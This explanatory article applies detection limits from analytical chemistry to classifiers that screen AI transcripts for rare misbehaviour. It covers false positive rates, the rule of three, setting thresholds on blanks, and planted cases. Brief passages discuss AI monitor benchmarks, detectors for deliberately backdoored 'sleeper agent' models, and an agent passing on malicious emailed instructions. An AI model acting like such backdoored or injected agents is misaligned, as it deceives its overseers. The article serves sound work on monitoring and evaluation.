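# Detection limits of classifiers and evaluations for rare events

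## What a detection limit is

A detection limit is the lowest level of a target that a method finds with a stated reliability, usually 95%. The term comes from analytical chemistry, where the target is a substance, such as lead in drinking water, and the level is its concentration. The same idea applies to classifiers and evaluations that search for rare things, such as tumours among healthy scans or the few sessions in which an AI system does something its operators would never have allowed. A method that works well on common, obvious cases may miss most of the rare or faint ones, so finding nothing means little until one knows how much the method could have missed.

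Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts. Each transcript records an AI system's inputs, outputs and tool calls (the commands it uses to operate other software) during one session. The company runs a classifier over all the transcripts to find the sessions in which the system misbehaved. Such a classifier is called a monitor if it is itself an AI model. The whole procedure, including any filters and the people who read what the classifier flags, is called a screen.

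### Recall, false positive rate, prevalence and precision

*Recall* is the share of real targets that the classifier flags. It is also called the true positive rate or, in medicine, sensitivity. The *false positive rate* is the share of target-free items that the classifier flags. In the company's case, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that are language models, instead uses a miss rate, which is one minus recall (20% here), and a false alarm rate, which is the same as the false positive rate.

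*Prevalence* is the share of items in the population that are real targets. To see how hard the classifier's task is, suppose prevalence is 1 in 10,000, though the company would not know this figure in practice. The 100,000 transcripts then hold 10 targets, and on average the classifier sorts the transcripts as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 8 | 2 | 10 |
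| Ordinary transcripts | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 108 | 99,892 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real targets: 8 out of 108, or about 7%. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript will find nothing wrong about thirteen times out of fourteen. Writing π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

As targets become rarer, precision falls, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, provided that the targets and the ordinary items remain the same in kind. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision between 0.97 and 0.99 on test data far from ordinary use, in which 144 of 165 runs of an AI agent on airline and retail tasks were failures. The paper then applies the formula to its combined detector, which has a recall of 0.632 at a false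 positive rate of 10%. Precision falls to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail, and to 0.06 if 1% do. At the company's rate of 1 in 10,000, the same detector would produce about 1,600 flags for every real failure it caught.

Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy. To guard against it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors on partial records of an AI system's behaviour, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, a figure taken from the rate of malicious user queries. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of targets and has a precision of at least 70%. It reports that no model it evaluated achieved the balance that reliable deployment requires. Those thresholds are lenient for rare events. A monitor that just met both would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%, and at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 fewer than 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

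### Deciding that something is there, and relying on the method to find it

Chemists have worked longest on how little a method can detect, and medical laboratories now distinguish three limits, which Armbruster and Pry (2008) define in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*. The *limit of blank* is the highest reading expected from a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance. Blanks can give readings because every measurement has some noise. The *limit of detection* is the lowest concentration that the method can reliably distinguish from a blank. The *limit of quantitation* is the lowest concentration that the method can measure within a preset error. The *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* from CLSI, which writes standards for clinical laboratories, states that the limit of blank is always below the limit of detection, which is never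 above the limit of quantitation.

The reason for having a separate limit of blank goes back to a 1968 paper by Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's account of the paper, also titled *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, Currie applied eight published methods of calculating the detection limit to one simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The results spanned a factor of nearly 1,000. Part of the trouble was that chemists used the same words for the smallest amount they could detect and the smallest amount they could measure.

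Currie's remedy was to consider two errors separately, declaring a signal when there is none and missing a signal that is there, and to fix the risk of each, by convention at 5%. In his own measurement, the detector records 200 background counts on average in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). If there is no source, the count will exceed this average by more than 23 in only 5% of measurements. So the *critical level* is 23 extra counts, above which the analyst decides that a signal is present.

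Now suppose a source adds 23 counts on average. Random variation will put the reading below the critical level about half the time, and the analyst will then miss the source. For the analyst to detect it in 95% of measurements, the source has to add about 49 counts on average, which is the *detection limit*. Measuring its strength with a standard deviation of 10% requires about 200 counts, roughly four times the detection limit.

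Currie's IUPAC recommendations, *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities* (1995), give the critical level and the detection limit different uses. An analyst uses the critical level to judge one result after the measurement. The detection limit describes the method, and its main use is in planning, to decide whether the method is good enough for the job. Currie also describes an older rule that used a single number for both, three standard deviations of the blank. This rule makes false alarms very rare (about 0.15%), but the laboratory misses half of all samples that are exactly at its stated limit.

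The same mistake is easy to make with transcripts. The company uses blanks to set its classifier's threshold, a critical level that 0.1% of ordinary transcripts score above. The classifier will miss about half the cases of a kind of misbehaviour whose scores centre on the threshold, so only misbehaviour that usually scores well above it is within the detection limit.

Blanks alone cannot show where that higher level lies. For this reason, Armbruster and Pry object to the traditional practice of measuring a blank some twenty times and adding two or more standard deviations to the mean. They quote an earlier criticism that it "defines only the ability to measure nothing". They propose also measuring samples that contain a small, known amount of the substance. The traditional method remains in use. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* (Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry,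 2021) gives a version with 3.3 standard deviations of the blank. This matches Currie's figure of 3.29 when readings follow the normal distribution and vary as much at low concentrations as they do in blanks. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold for a classifier, since targets may differ from one another far more than ordinary transcripts do.

A detection limit also has to cover the whole procedure. Currie accepts limits for an instrument alone as valid in their own domain, but warns that the full process, including sampling and preparing material, may perform far worse. Here the monitor is the instrument. If a filter discards half of the targets before the monitor sees them, or a tired reviewer dismisses a true flag, the whole screen has lower recall than the monitor. More than half a century after Currie's paper, ASTM, the standards organisation, still describes the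 detection limit as a source of controversy, with many formulations and abbreviations. Readers of a published limit therefore need to check which definition it uses.

### Prevalence, faintness and probability per run

Outside chemistry, "detection limit" has a further ambiguity because it can refer to quantities with different units that cannot be converted into one another.

For a screen of many items, the limit is usually the lowest prevalence at which the screen will detect that the target is present. Suppose the company's 100,000 transcripts are a random sample of its traffic, and its reviewers read every flagged transcript and recognise every real target. The screen then has a 95% chance of finding at least one target once prevalence reaches about 1 in 27,000, a figure that depends on recall and the number of transcripts. Reviewers need to read the flagged transcripts because the number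 of false alarms varies by about 10 between batches of this size, so 8 real flags on top of 100 false ones would not stand out in the total.

When a classifier judges a single item, its detection limit is the faintest case it can catch. Chemists use the term in this sense. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* defines the limit of a test for a tuberculosis antigen in sputum as the lowest concentration that the test consistently detects. The researchers made 120 measurements on sputum without the antigen and 120 on sputum with a little added. Misbehaviour in a transcript has no natural concentration, so a limit of this kind requires choosing a scale, such as the number of sabotaged lines in a long change to a program. A monitor could catch every case with twenty such lines and hardly any with one.

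An evaluation that runs an AI system repeatedly to test for a failure has another kind of limit, the smallest failure probability per run that it can detect. With 3,000 runs and a check that catches every failure, that limit is about 1 in 1,000.

A good figure on one of these scales does not make up for a bad one on another. An evaluation of 300 runs has only a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, even if its checks never miss. A screen of ten million transcripts will find no targets if they are all too faint for its classifier to detect.

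### The rule of three

The figure for 3,000 runs comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of the event in one run. The probability that the run passes without it is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent runs all do is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% coincidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

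p ≈ 3/n.

If an event occurs in none of n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients and credits the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. The rule also works reasonably well for smaller series. For 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, while the exact calculation gives 14%.

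Eypasch and colleagues were responding to a wave of reports on keyhole surgery that claimed no deaths, or even no complications. They took published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated how high the risk could still have been. Depending on the series, it could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations, or as high as 12 in 100. A short record with no such events is compatible with both a safe procedure and a dangerous one, so they called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a method on the strength of single studies.

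A planner can also use the rule to choose the number of runs. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, an evaluation needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

The rule is also a special case of Currie's detection limit. If the background is exactly zero, a single count is enough to decide that something is there, so the critical level is zero. A source that produces three counts on average will produce none in 5% of measurements, and NIST's account gives 3.00 counts as Currie's exact limit for this case. Likewise, an evaluation with no false alarms has a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure if the expected number is three. If false alarms are possible, a single flag is not enough to establish that a failure occurred, and the rule no longer applies unless somebody can sort the true flags from the false ones.

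Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The calculation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if every run has the same chance of failure and the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the next. Currie gives a laboratory example in which successive readings from one instrument reflect the instrument's own steadiness, so treating them as independent measurements of the whole process makes the result look more precise than it is. The same error is easy to make when evaluating AI systems. Suppose an evaluator writes 10 tasks, runs each of them 100 times and sees no failure. The rule of three applied to 1,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.3%. But if some tasks always provoke the failure and others never do, the evaluator has made only 10 observations. The exact calculation for 10 observations gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of such tasks that provoke the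 failure. Evaluations usually fall between full independence and complete dependence on the task, and the number of runs alone is not enough to determine where.

### Why accuracy and the area under the ROC curve do not give a detection limit

Reports on classifiers often lead with *accuracy*, the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly. The company's classifier has an accuracy of 99.9%. A program that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be right about all 99,990 ordinary transcripts and wrong only about the 10 targets. When targets are this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

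The ROC curve plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that this area does not depend on how common failures are. It is therefore convenient for comparing classifiers across datasets, but it does not show how precision changes as targets become rare.

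Most of the area also comes from false positive rates too high for any usable screen, so a classifier can have a high area and still miss every target at a practical rate. A classifier that scores every target above 99% of the ordinary transcripts and below the remaining 1% has an area of 0.99. It catches none of the 10 targets at the company's false positive rate of 0.1%, and the company would have to accept 1,000 false alarms to catch them. A second classifier scores 80% of the targets above every ordinary transcript and ranks the other 20% at random among them. Its area is 0.90, yet it finds 8 of the 10 targets without any false alarms.

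Both measures also average over the targets in the test set. If most of those were blatant, a high score is little evidence that faint ones will be detected. Neither measure includes the number of items searched, which is needed to work out the lowest prevalence that a screen would reveal. That calculation also requires the recall at the false positive rate the screen will use, measured on targets as faint as the ones that matter.

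## Measuring false alarms on material without the target

Measuring a detection limit starts with blanks, which are samples without the target, because they show how high readings go when there is nothing to detect. A laboratory uses blanks to calculate its limit of blank. A classifier's developer can similarly use examples without the target to choose a threshold and estimate how many false alarms it will produce.

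### The limit of blank in the laboratory

The limit of blank is usually the level that only 5% of blank readings exceed. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the laboratory can calculate it with a formula that Armbruster and Pry give:

limit of blank = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × their standard deviation.

The factor is 1.645 because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

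Blank readings should vary for all the reasons that routine readings will. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* spread its 120 blank readings over four pools of sputum, three days, two batches of reagent and two analysers. Readings from one pool on one day would probably have agreed more closely, making the limit too low. Laboratories often use far fewer readings. A CLSI guide sets a minimum of 20 blank readings for verifying a limit that has already been claimed, and *Analytical Validation and Preliminary Clinical Evaluation of Plasma Carboxylesterase 1*, on a blood test for fatty liver, uses 16. With so few readings, the result depends on assuming a normal distribution, since only about one reading will fall in the top 5%.

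That assumption failed for Yang, Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma*. They ran their test for tau, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, 60 times on a salt solution that contained none. Most readings fell between −0.12 and −0.08 picograms per millilitre (noise and calibration can push a reading below zero), but a few were higher, reaching 0.04. So they used CLSI's rank-based method for such cases. They sorted the readings and took the value at position 0.95 × 60 + 0.5 = 57.5, halfway between the 57th reading (0.00) and the 58th (0.02). This gave a limit of blank of 0.01, and three of the 60 readings (5%) exceed it. The formula for normally distributed readings gives a limit of about −0.032, which five readings exceed, for a false alarm rate of 8%.

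### Choosing a classifier's threshold

The normal formula is even riskier for a classifier, because the company with 100,000 transcripts wants a false positive rate of 0.1%, not 5%. For a rate of 0.1%, the formula sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 0.02 in the tau data. If the readings were normally distributed, one in 1,000 would exceed that level, but three of the 60 reach it. A formula fitted to the bulk of the readings predicts the most extreme ones poorly, and the threshold for a rare target depends on those extremes.

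So the company should rank its blanks too. Suppose it has 10,000 transcripts that it believes are harmless. It could run the classifier on them and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that the classifier flags 0.1% of them. But another 10,000 blanks would have given a slightly different threshold, and roughly half of thresholds chosen this way have an actual false positive rate above 0.1%.

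To be 95% confident, the company needs a margin, and it can calculate one without knowing the shape of the distribution. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless transcripts exceed. Any threshold at or above q keeps the false positive rate at or below α. The company does not know q, but each blank has a probability α of scoring above it, so the number of blanks above q follows a binomial distribution. If at least k blanks score above q, then the k-th highest blank score is also above q and makes a safe threshold. The company therefore finds the largest k for which

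P(at least k of the m blanks score above q) ≥ 95%

and flags only transcripts that score higher than the k-th highest blank. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, write out an equivalent procedure as an algorithm, counting ranks from the bottom.

With 10,000 blanks and a target of 0.1%, about 10 blanks should score above q, and k is 5. The classifier flags only four of the 10,000 blanks, or 0.04%. With 100,000 blanks, it could flag about 83, or 0.08%. The stricter threshold lowers recall somewhat, but using more blanks reduces this loss.

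### How many blanks a claim needs

If there are too few blanks, even the highest-scoring one is not a safe threshold. It falls short of q if every blank does, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence this probability can be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This is the rule of three in another form. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) derives the minimum for any classifier that produces a score. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates it for systems that look for defects in photographs of factory products, and also works out what 150 blanks can support:

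| Target false positive rate | Fewest blanks for 95% confidence | Blanks above the threshold, out of 150 | Confidence with 150 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 | 96.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 2 | 98.2% |
| 2% | 149 | 0 | 95.2% |
| 1% | 299 | 0 | 77.9% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 0 | 52.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0 | 13.9% |

A team with 150 blanks cannot support a claim of a 1% false alarm rate at 95% confidence, however good its classifier is. It has to collect more blanks, accept a higher rate or settle for less confidence. According to the 2016 paper, more training data may help a classifier catch more targets, but it does not help support the claim, because the calculation depends only on blanks that the developer kept out of training. With exactly 2,995 blanks, the company's minimum, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single odd transcript could raise it and greatly reduce the classifier's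 recall.

The 95% is how often the procedure works, so any one threshold can still fail. Deng used 150 blanks to set each threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 10%. On one collection of photographs, the average rates on separate defect-free images were between 4.8% and 6.8%, about what one would expect when 8 of the 150 blanks exceed each threshold. On a second collection, of magnetic tiles, Deng set six thresholds, and one of them produced false alarms on 12.3% of 786 further images. The guarantee allows for an occasional miss like this, but it also assumes that the images are independent, which the tile collection's documentation does not establish.

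Once the threshold is set, the developer should count how many fresh blanks score above it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that the code for DonkeyRail, a public classifier, calculated its reported rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting. DonkeyRail compares an AI agent's email with the emails the agent has retrieved, and raises an alert if the overlap suggests that the agent is passing on a malicious instruction. One version had a reported false positive rate of 50%, while a direct count gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. For each of the 21 versions, the reported false positive rate, recall or both were wrong.

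### Comparing detectors at the same low false positive rate

Blanks also allow a fair comparison of detectors for rare targets. The developer sets every detector to the same low false positive rate and compares their recall. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued for this method in privacy research in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a model's training data included a particular record, such as one patient's file. Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by accuracy or the area under the ROC curve.

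Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. The two have the same accuracy, but only attack A exposes anyone. The researchers then tested a simple real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. Its accuracy was 60%, but its recall was zero at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. It nevertheless has a larger area under the ROC curve than attack A, which scores about 0.51. The researchers recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the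 low rates that an ordinary plot compresses at its left edge.

A detector can have a high area under the curve and still miss most targets at a low false positive rate. In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic published detectors for "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detectors use a model's internal activity, and their areas under the curve were above 0.99. In a comment reproduced in *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*, Monte M, a co-author of the post, gave the recall for the main result as 97% at a false positive rate of 5%, 89% at 1%, and 26% at 0.1%. Among 100,000 transcripts with 10 targets, such a detector would catch about nine targets and raise 1,000 false alarms at the 1% rate, or catch two or three and raise 100 at the 0.1% rate.

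Recall at a single low false positive rate can also vary a great deal from sample to sample, because it depends on the scores of a few high-scoring blanks. Across three random splits of the data, the area under the curve for one of Deng's detectors averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006, while recall on small defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. (The area also covered other kinds of defect, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, therefore reports recall at low false positive rates together with a partial area, which covers only the low end of the curve and is more stable than a single point.

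The full area remains useful while a detector is in development. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold, and it uses every target and every blank in the test set. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends it when the threshold is uncertain and the budget of items to flag is fixed. Once the budget is known, the paper recommends measures such as recall among the top-scoring items. A company whose reviewers can read 100 out of 100,000 transcripts knows its budget. Since nearly all flags are false when targets are rare, its recall among the top 100 is almost the same as its recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

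*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) defends the full area under the ROC curve against the area under the precision-recall curve, a popular substitute when targets are rare. It argues, among other things, that the ROC area gives every false positive the same weight, so it does not favour improvements in one part of the ranking over another. That is useful in a general comparison, but a drawback when only the top 0.1% of scores will ever lead to a flag.

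### Targets hidden among the blanks

Unlike a chemist, who can prepare a solution that contains no tau, the company has only transcripts in which nobody has noticed anything wrong, and some of them may contain the misbehaviour it is looking for.

Even a few targets among the blanks can distort the measurement, because a good classifier gives them the highest scores. Suppose that 10 of the company's 10,000 blanks are really targets, and that all 10 outscore every harmless transcript. If the company sets its threshold to flag 0.1% of the blanks, the classifier will flag exactly these 10. The company will record a false positive rate of 0.1%, although the classifier has raised no false alarms. The threshold will also be much too high, so the classifier will miss later targets that score slightly lower than these 10.

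The company can fix this by reading the flagged blanks and those just below the threshold. If a reader finds a target, the company removes it from the blanks, recalculates the threshold and reads any transcripts that are now above it. It does not have to read all 10,000, because one low-scoring target left among them would hardly change the false positive rate.

Another approach is to use blanks that are very unlikely to contain the target. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector of documents whose ideas came from an AI system. They set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on about 80,000 web documents that an existing detector had labelled as human. Those labels can be wrong, so they also measured false alarms on 10,000 documents from a collection that predates ChatGPT.

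Cleaner blanks may be less realistic, however. Old web pages differ from new ones in more than their authorship. Yang and colleagues measured their limit of blank in salt solution, although the test is meant for blood plasma. Plasma without tau would have been hard to find, since healthy volunteers averaged about 13 picograms per millilitre, more than a thousand times the limit of blank. CLSI accepts prepared samples only if they perform like samples from patients. Transcripts from an older AI system that was incapable of the misbehaviour would also differ from current ones in other ways. They could serve as a check, but it is better to set the threshold using current transcripts, after reading the highest-scoring ones.

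### Thresholds that do not carry over

Even clean, realistic blanks can only support a threshold for material of the same kind. Xiao tested this with DonkeyRail and two language models, Luna and Sol, which answered emails as assistants. Each model wrote 192 legitimate replies to set the threshold: 48 acknowledgements, 48 quotations, 48 paraphrases and 48 that reused a template. Xiao chose each model's threshold so that at most three of its 192 replies could raise an alert, and none did. Each model then wrote another 192 legitimate replies to requests with new wording, based on source emails in new formats. DonkeyRail raised false alerts on 15 of Luna's new replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

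The absence of alerts in the first 192 replies only supports an upper limit of about 1.6% on the false positive rate, even for further replies of the same kind. The replies also came from just 24 request templates. If all replies to one template behaved alike, there would be only 24 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 12%. Chance could then explain Luna's 7.8%, but hardly Sol's 35.9%.

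Xiao changed the requests and the formats together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In an earlier experiment that used the same three request templates to set the threshold and to test it, the threshold produced no false alerts on the test replies. A developer who randomly splits one set of transcripts in half is running much the same test, since both halves contain the same kinds of task. Holding back whole groups, such as all the transcripts from certain users or types of task, is a harder and more informative test.

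The false positive rate also depends on the mix of messages tested. At its default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 96 of the test replies in which Sol quoted an email or reused a template, two of the 48 paraphrases and none of the 48 acknowledgements. The overall rate was 51% because half of the test replies quoted an email or reused a template. If such replies made up 2% of a company's email and acknowledgements made up the rest, the same results would imply a rate of about 2%.

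Deng advises considering a new threshold after any change to the detector, the cameras, the lighting or the production process, and whenever the scores of normal items start to shift. For transcripts, the equivalent changes would include a new version of the AI system, new tools and new kinds of task. Between such changes, the company can track the share of transcripts flagged, which is a running estimate of the false positive rate because almost every flag is a false alarm. The company expects about 108 flags in 100,000 transcripts, but would get about 7,800 if its threshold failed as badly as Luna's. A loss of recall is much harder to notice from this share, because only eight of the 108 expected flags are true.

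## Planting cases at known ratios

Testers can use blanks to count a method's false alarms, but to count the targets it misses, they must know how many targets the material contains. The simplest way to know is to plant them. Laboratories call a planted case a spike-in, and software testers call it a seeded error. After planting the targets, testers can make them rarer or fainter, step by step, until the method starts to miss them.

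### Adding a little of the target

The tuberculosis test described earlier gives a concentration for every sample, so its developers needed only blanks and some samples with very little antigen. The 120 blank readings in *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* averaged 1.35 picograms per millilitre with a standard deviation of 1.02, which puts the limit of blank at 3.03. The 120 readings with a little antigen added had a standard deviation of 2.21. For 95% of readings to exceed the limit of blank, the true concentration has to be 1.645 of these standard deviations above it:

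limit of detection = 3.03 + 1.645 × 2.21 = 6.67 picograms per millilitre.

The readings varied more than twice as much with antigen as without it. Measuring only blanks and assuming the same variation at low concentrations would have given a detection limit of about 4.7. The test would detect only about 78% of samples at that concentration.

A planted case tests only the steps it goes through. The researchers extracted antigen in a salt solution, then added it to sputum that had already been through extraction. Their detection limit therefore doesn't account for antigen that a laboratory loses while extracting it from a patient's sputum. For the same reason, the company with 100,000 transcripts should add its planted transcripts before the first filter, rather than right before the classifier.

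### The dilution series

Many tests give only a yes or no result, so a laboratory has to run a dilution series to find out how often they give a yes at each of several levels. The steps below include the choices that *Analytical Performance and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Multiplex RT-qPCR Platform* reports for a test for germ genes in spinal fluid.

1. Find the limit roughly. The researchers tested concentrations from 100 to 8,100 genome copies per millilitre, four times each, and took the lowest one that the test always detected as their candidate, X.
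2. Choose levels around the candidate. They used 2X, X, X/2, X/3 and X/4. Levels that the test always or never detects do little to locate the limit.
3. Plant the target in real background material, in this case spinal fluid that had tested negative.
4. Repeat each level many times. They used 24 repeats.
5. Mix in some blanks, and do not let whoever reads the results know which samples are which. Otherwise expectation may settle the doubtful readings.
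6. Record the share of repeats detected at each level.
7. Fit a curve to these shares and read off the level that the test detects 95% of the time.
8. Test the claimed limit again on fresh samples. The researchers required at least 23 detections out of 24.

The curve in step 7 is usually a probit curve,

share detected = Φ(a + bx),

where x is the level or its logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. The fit chooses a and b to match the observed shares as closely as possible. Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, the detection limit is x = (1.645 − a)/b. A logistic curve has nearly the same S shape, with 2.94 in place of 1.645.

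Klimova, Close and colleagues (2025) give a full set of counts in *Analytical validation of a circulating tumor DNA assay using PhasED-Seq technology*. Their test checks the blood for remaining traces of lymphoma during or after treatment by searching for DNA molecules with two or more neighbouring mutations that match the patient's tumour. The researchers combined DNA from four patients, diluted it to six levels with DNA from healthy donors, and tested each level ten times.

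| Mutant molecules per million | Repeats detected |
|---|---|
| 4.83 | 10 of 10 |
| 2.42 | 10 of 10 |
| 1.21 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.15 | 2 of 10 |
| 0 | 0 of 4 |

The probit curve reaches 95% detection at 0.66 per million. Ten repeats at one level could not establish a 95% limit, because even ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The curve compensates by using all the levels together, but this requires assuming that detection rises with concentration in a particular way. The researchers fitted the curve to the concentration itself. Fitting it to the logarithm of the concentration gives a limit of about 0.77 per million from the same counts.

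The result also depends on very few samples. Klimova, Roff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Potential Sources of Variability on the Analytical Performance*, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.90 per million for the detection limit. When they analysed the dilution series with a list of mutations from the patients' blood instead of their tumours, the test detected one more repeat at each of two levels, and the limit fell to 0.54 per million.

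Some laboratories don't fit a curve and instead report the lowest tested level with at least 95% detection. *Analytical validation of a homologous recombination deficiency signature (HRDsig)* uses this method for a test of DNA repair defects in tumours, based on 282 runs. The method doesn't assume a shape for the curve, but the result can only be one of the levels tested. For the lymphoma counts it would be 1.21, nearly twice the fitted limit.

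### Repeats that vary, and a second check

Repeats, like blank readings, should vary as much as routine use does. *Analytical validation of NeXT Personal®, an ultra-sensitive personalized circulating tumor DNA assay* reports 70 runs at seven levels, divided between two batches of reagents. The detection limit was 1.80 parts per million with one batch and 3.45 with the other, and the paper reports the higher figure as the assay's limit. *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers* (Demos, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the highest limit from its reagent batches. A tester working with transcripts could plant the same misbehaviour in different tasks, written by different people.

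The final check can show that a fitted limit is too low. In *A qPCR assay for the detection of Phytophthora abietivora*, a test for a Christmas tree disease had a fitted limit of 6.16 copies of the target gene per reaction. In 20 more runs at that level, the test detected only 75% of the samples. It reached 95% at 10 copies. The retest did not contradict the fit, because the original confidence interval ran from 4.65 to 22.17 copies, but quoting 6.16 alone would have overstated the test's sensitivity.

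A check with 24 repeats is fairly weak. If the true detection rate is 95%, the check will pass, with 23 or more detections, only about 66% of the time. If the true rate is 90%, it will still pass about 29% of the time. The check mainly catches large errors, since a rate of 80% would pass only about 3% of the time.

A probit curve with a positive slope always rises to 100%, which assumes that every target becomes detectable once there is enough of it. That is reasonable in chemistry, but a classifier may miss some misbehaviour however blatant it is, for example because a filter has removed the transcript or because the classifier handles the language badly. If detection plateaus at 80%, no level reaches 95% detection, and a fitted curve that reports one is wrong. A tester should therefore include some blatant cases and check the raw detection rates before fitting a curve.

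### Which levels to plant in transcripts

A series that varies how faint the sabotage is would be the closest parallel to the chemist's. The company could plant transcripts with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 sabotaged lines of code, repeat each level in many different tasks, and find the number of lines at which the classifier catches 95% of cases. It can't calculate in advance how the detection rate varies with the number of lines.

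If the classifier scores each transcript separately, a planted case gets the same score whether 10 or 1,000 cases are planted among 100,000 transcripts. The company can therefore plant enough cases to measure recall well and calculate what would happen at lower ratios. This does not work for the people who read the flags, because they may well behave differently when targets are rare. If the classifier catches 80 of 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 71% to 87%. That interval accounts only for chance variation and applies only to targets like the planted ones.

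### The sampling floor

Even a perfect test cannot detect a target that is absent from the sample. When the target is very rare, the chance that the sample contains none of it often sets the detection limit.

Suppose a screen examines N items from a large population with prevalence p, and has recall r. Each item has a probability of pr of being a target that the screen catches, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − exp(−Npr). By the rule of three, this reaches 95% when Npr is about 3. The lowest prevalence that the screen can reliably reveal is therefore

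p ≈ 3/(Nr).

This is the *sampling floor*. A screen that misses a fifth of all targets has the same floor as one that catches every target in four-fifths as many items. For the company, Nr is 80,000, which gives the limit of about 1 in 27,000 mentioned earlier. At that rate, the 100,000 transcripts would contain between three and four targets on average, and the classifier would catch three.

Biologists use the same calculation. *A novel droplet digital PCR human mtDNA assay for fecal source tracking* applies it to a test for human waste in water. *Use and Misuse of Cq in qPCR Data Analysis and Reporting* gives about three copies per reaction as the best possible detection limit for a gene test that can detect a single copy. Many tests come close, including the lymphoma test, whose limit corresponds to 3.11 mutant molecules. *Development of a triplex crystal digital RT-PCR* reports limits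 between 4.0 and 5.2 copies for three pig viruses, based on 20 repeats at each of six levels.

Once a method is near the floor, a better classifier helps little. Raising the company's recall from 80% to 100% would move the floor only from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 33,000, while doubling the number of transcripts would move it to 1 in 53,000. Klimova and colleagues similarly note that their test has so few false alarms that using more DNA would lower its limit further.

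Ching, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Analytical evaluation of the clonoSEQ Assay for establishing measurable (minimal) residual disease*, found that testing more DNA greatly lowered the ratio of cancer cells they could detect. They diluted DNA from 66 patients with leukaemia or myeloma, and from three cancer cell lines, with DNA from the bone marrow of seven healthy people. Combining results from samples of 500 nanograms and 20 micrograms, they put the detection limit at 1.903 cancer cells. That is about 1 cell in 40,000 in the smaller sample and 1 in 1.6 million in the larger one, which contained DNA from some three million cells. A limit given as a ratio therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the amount of material tested.

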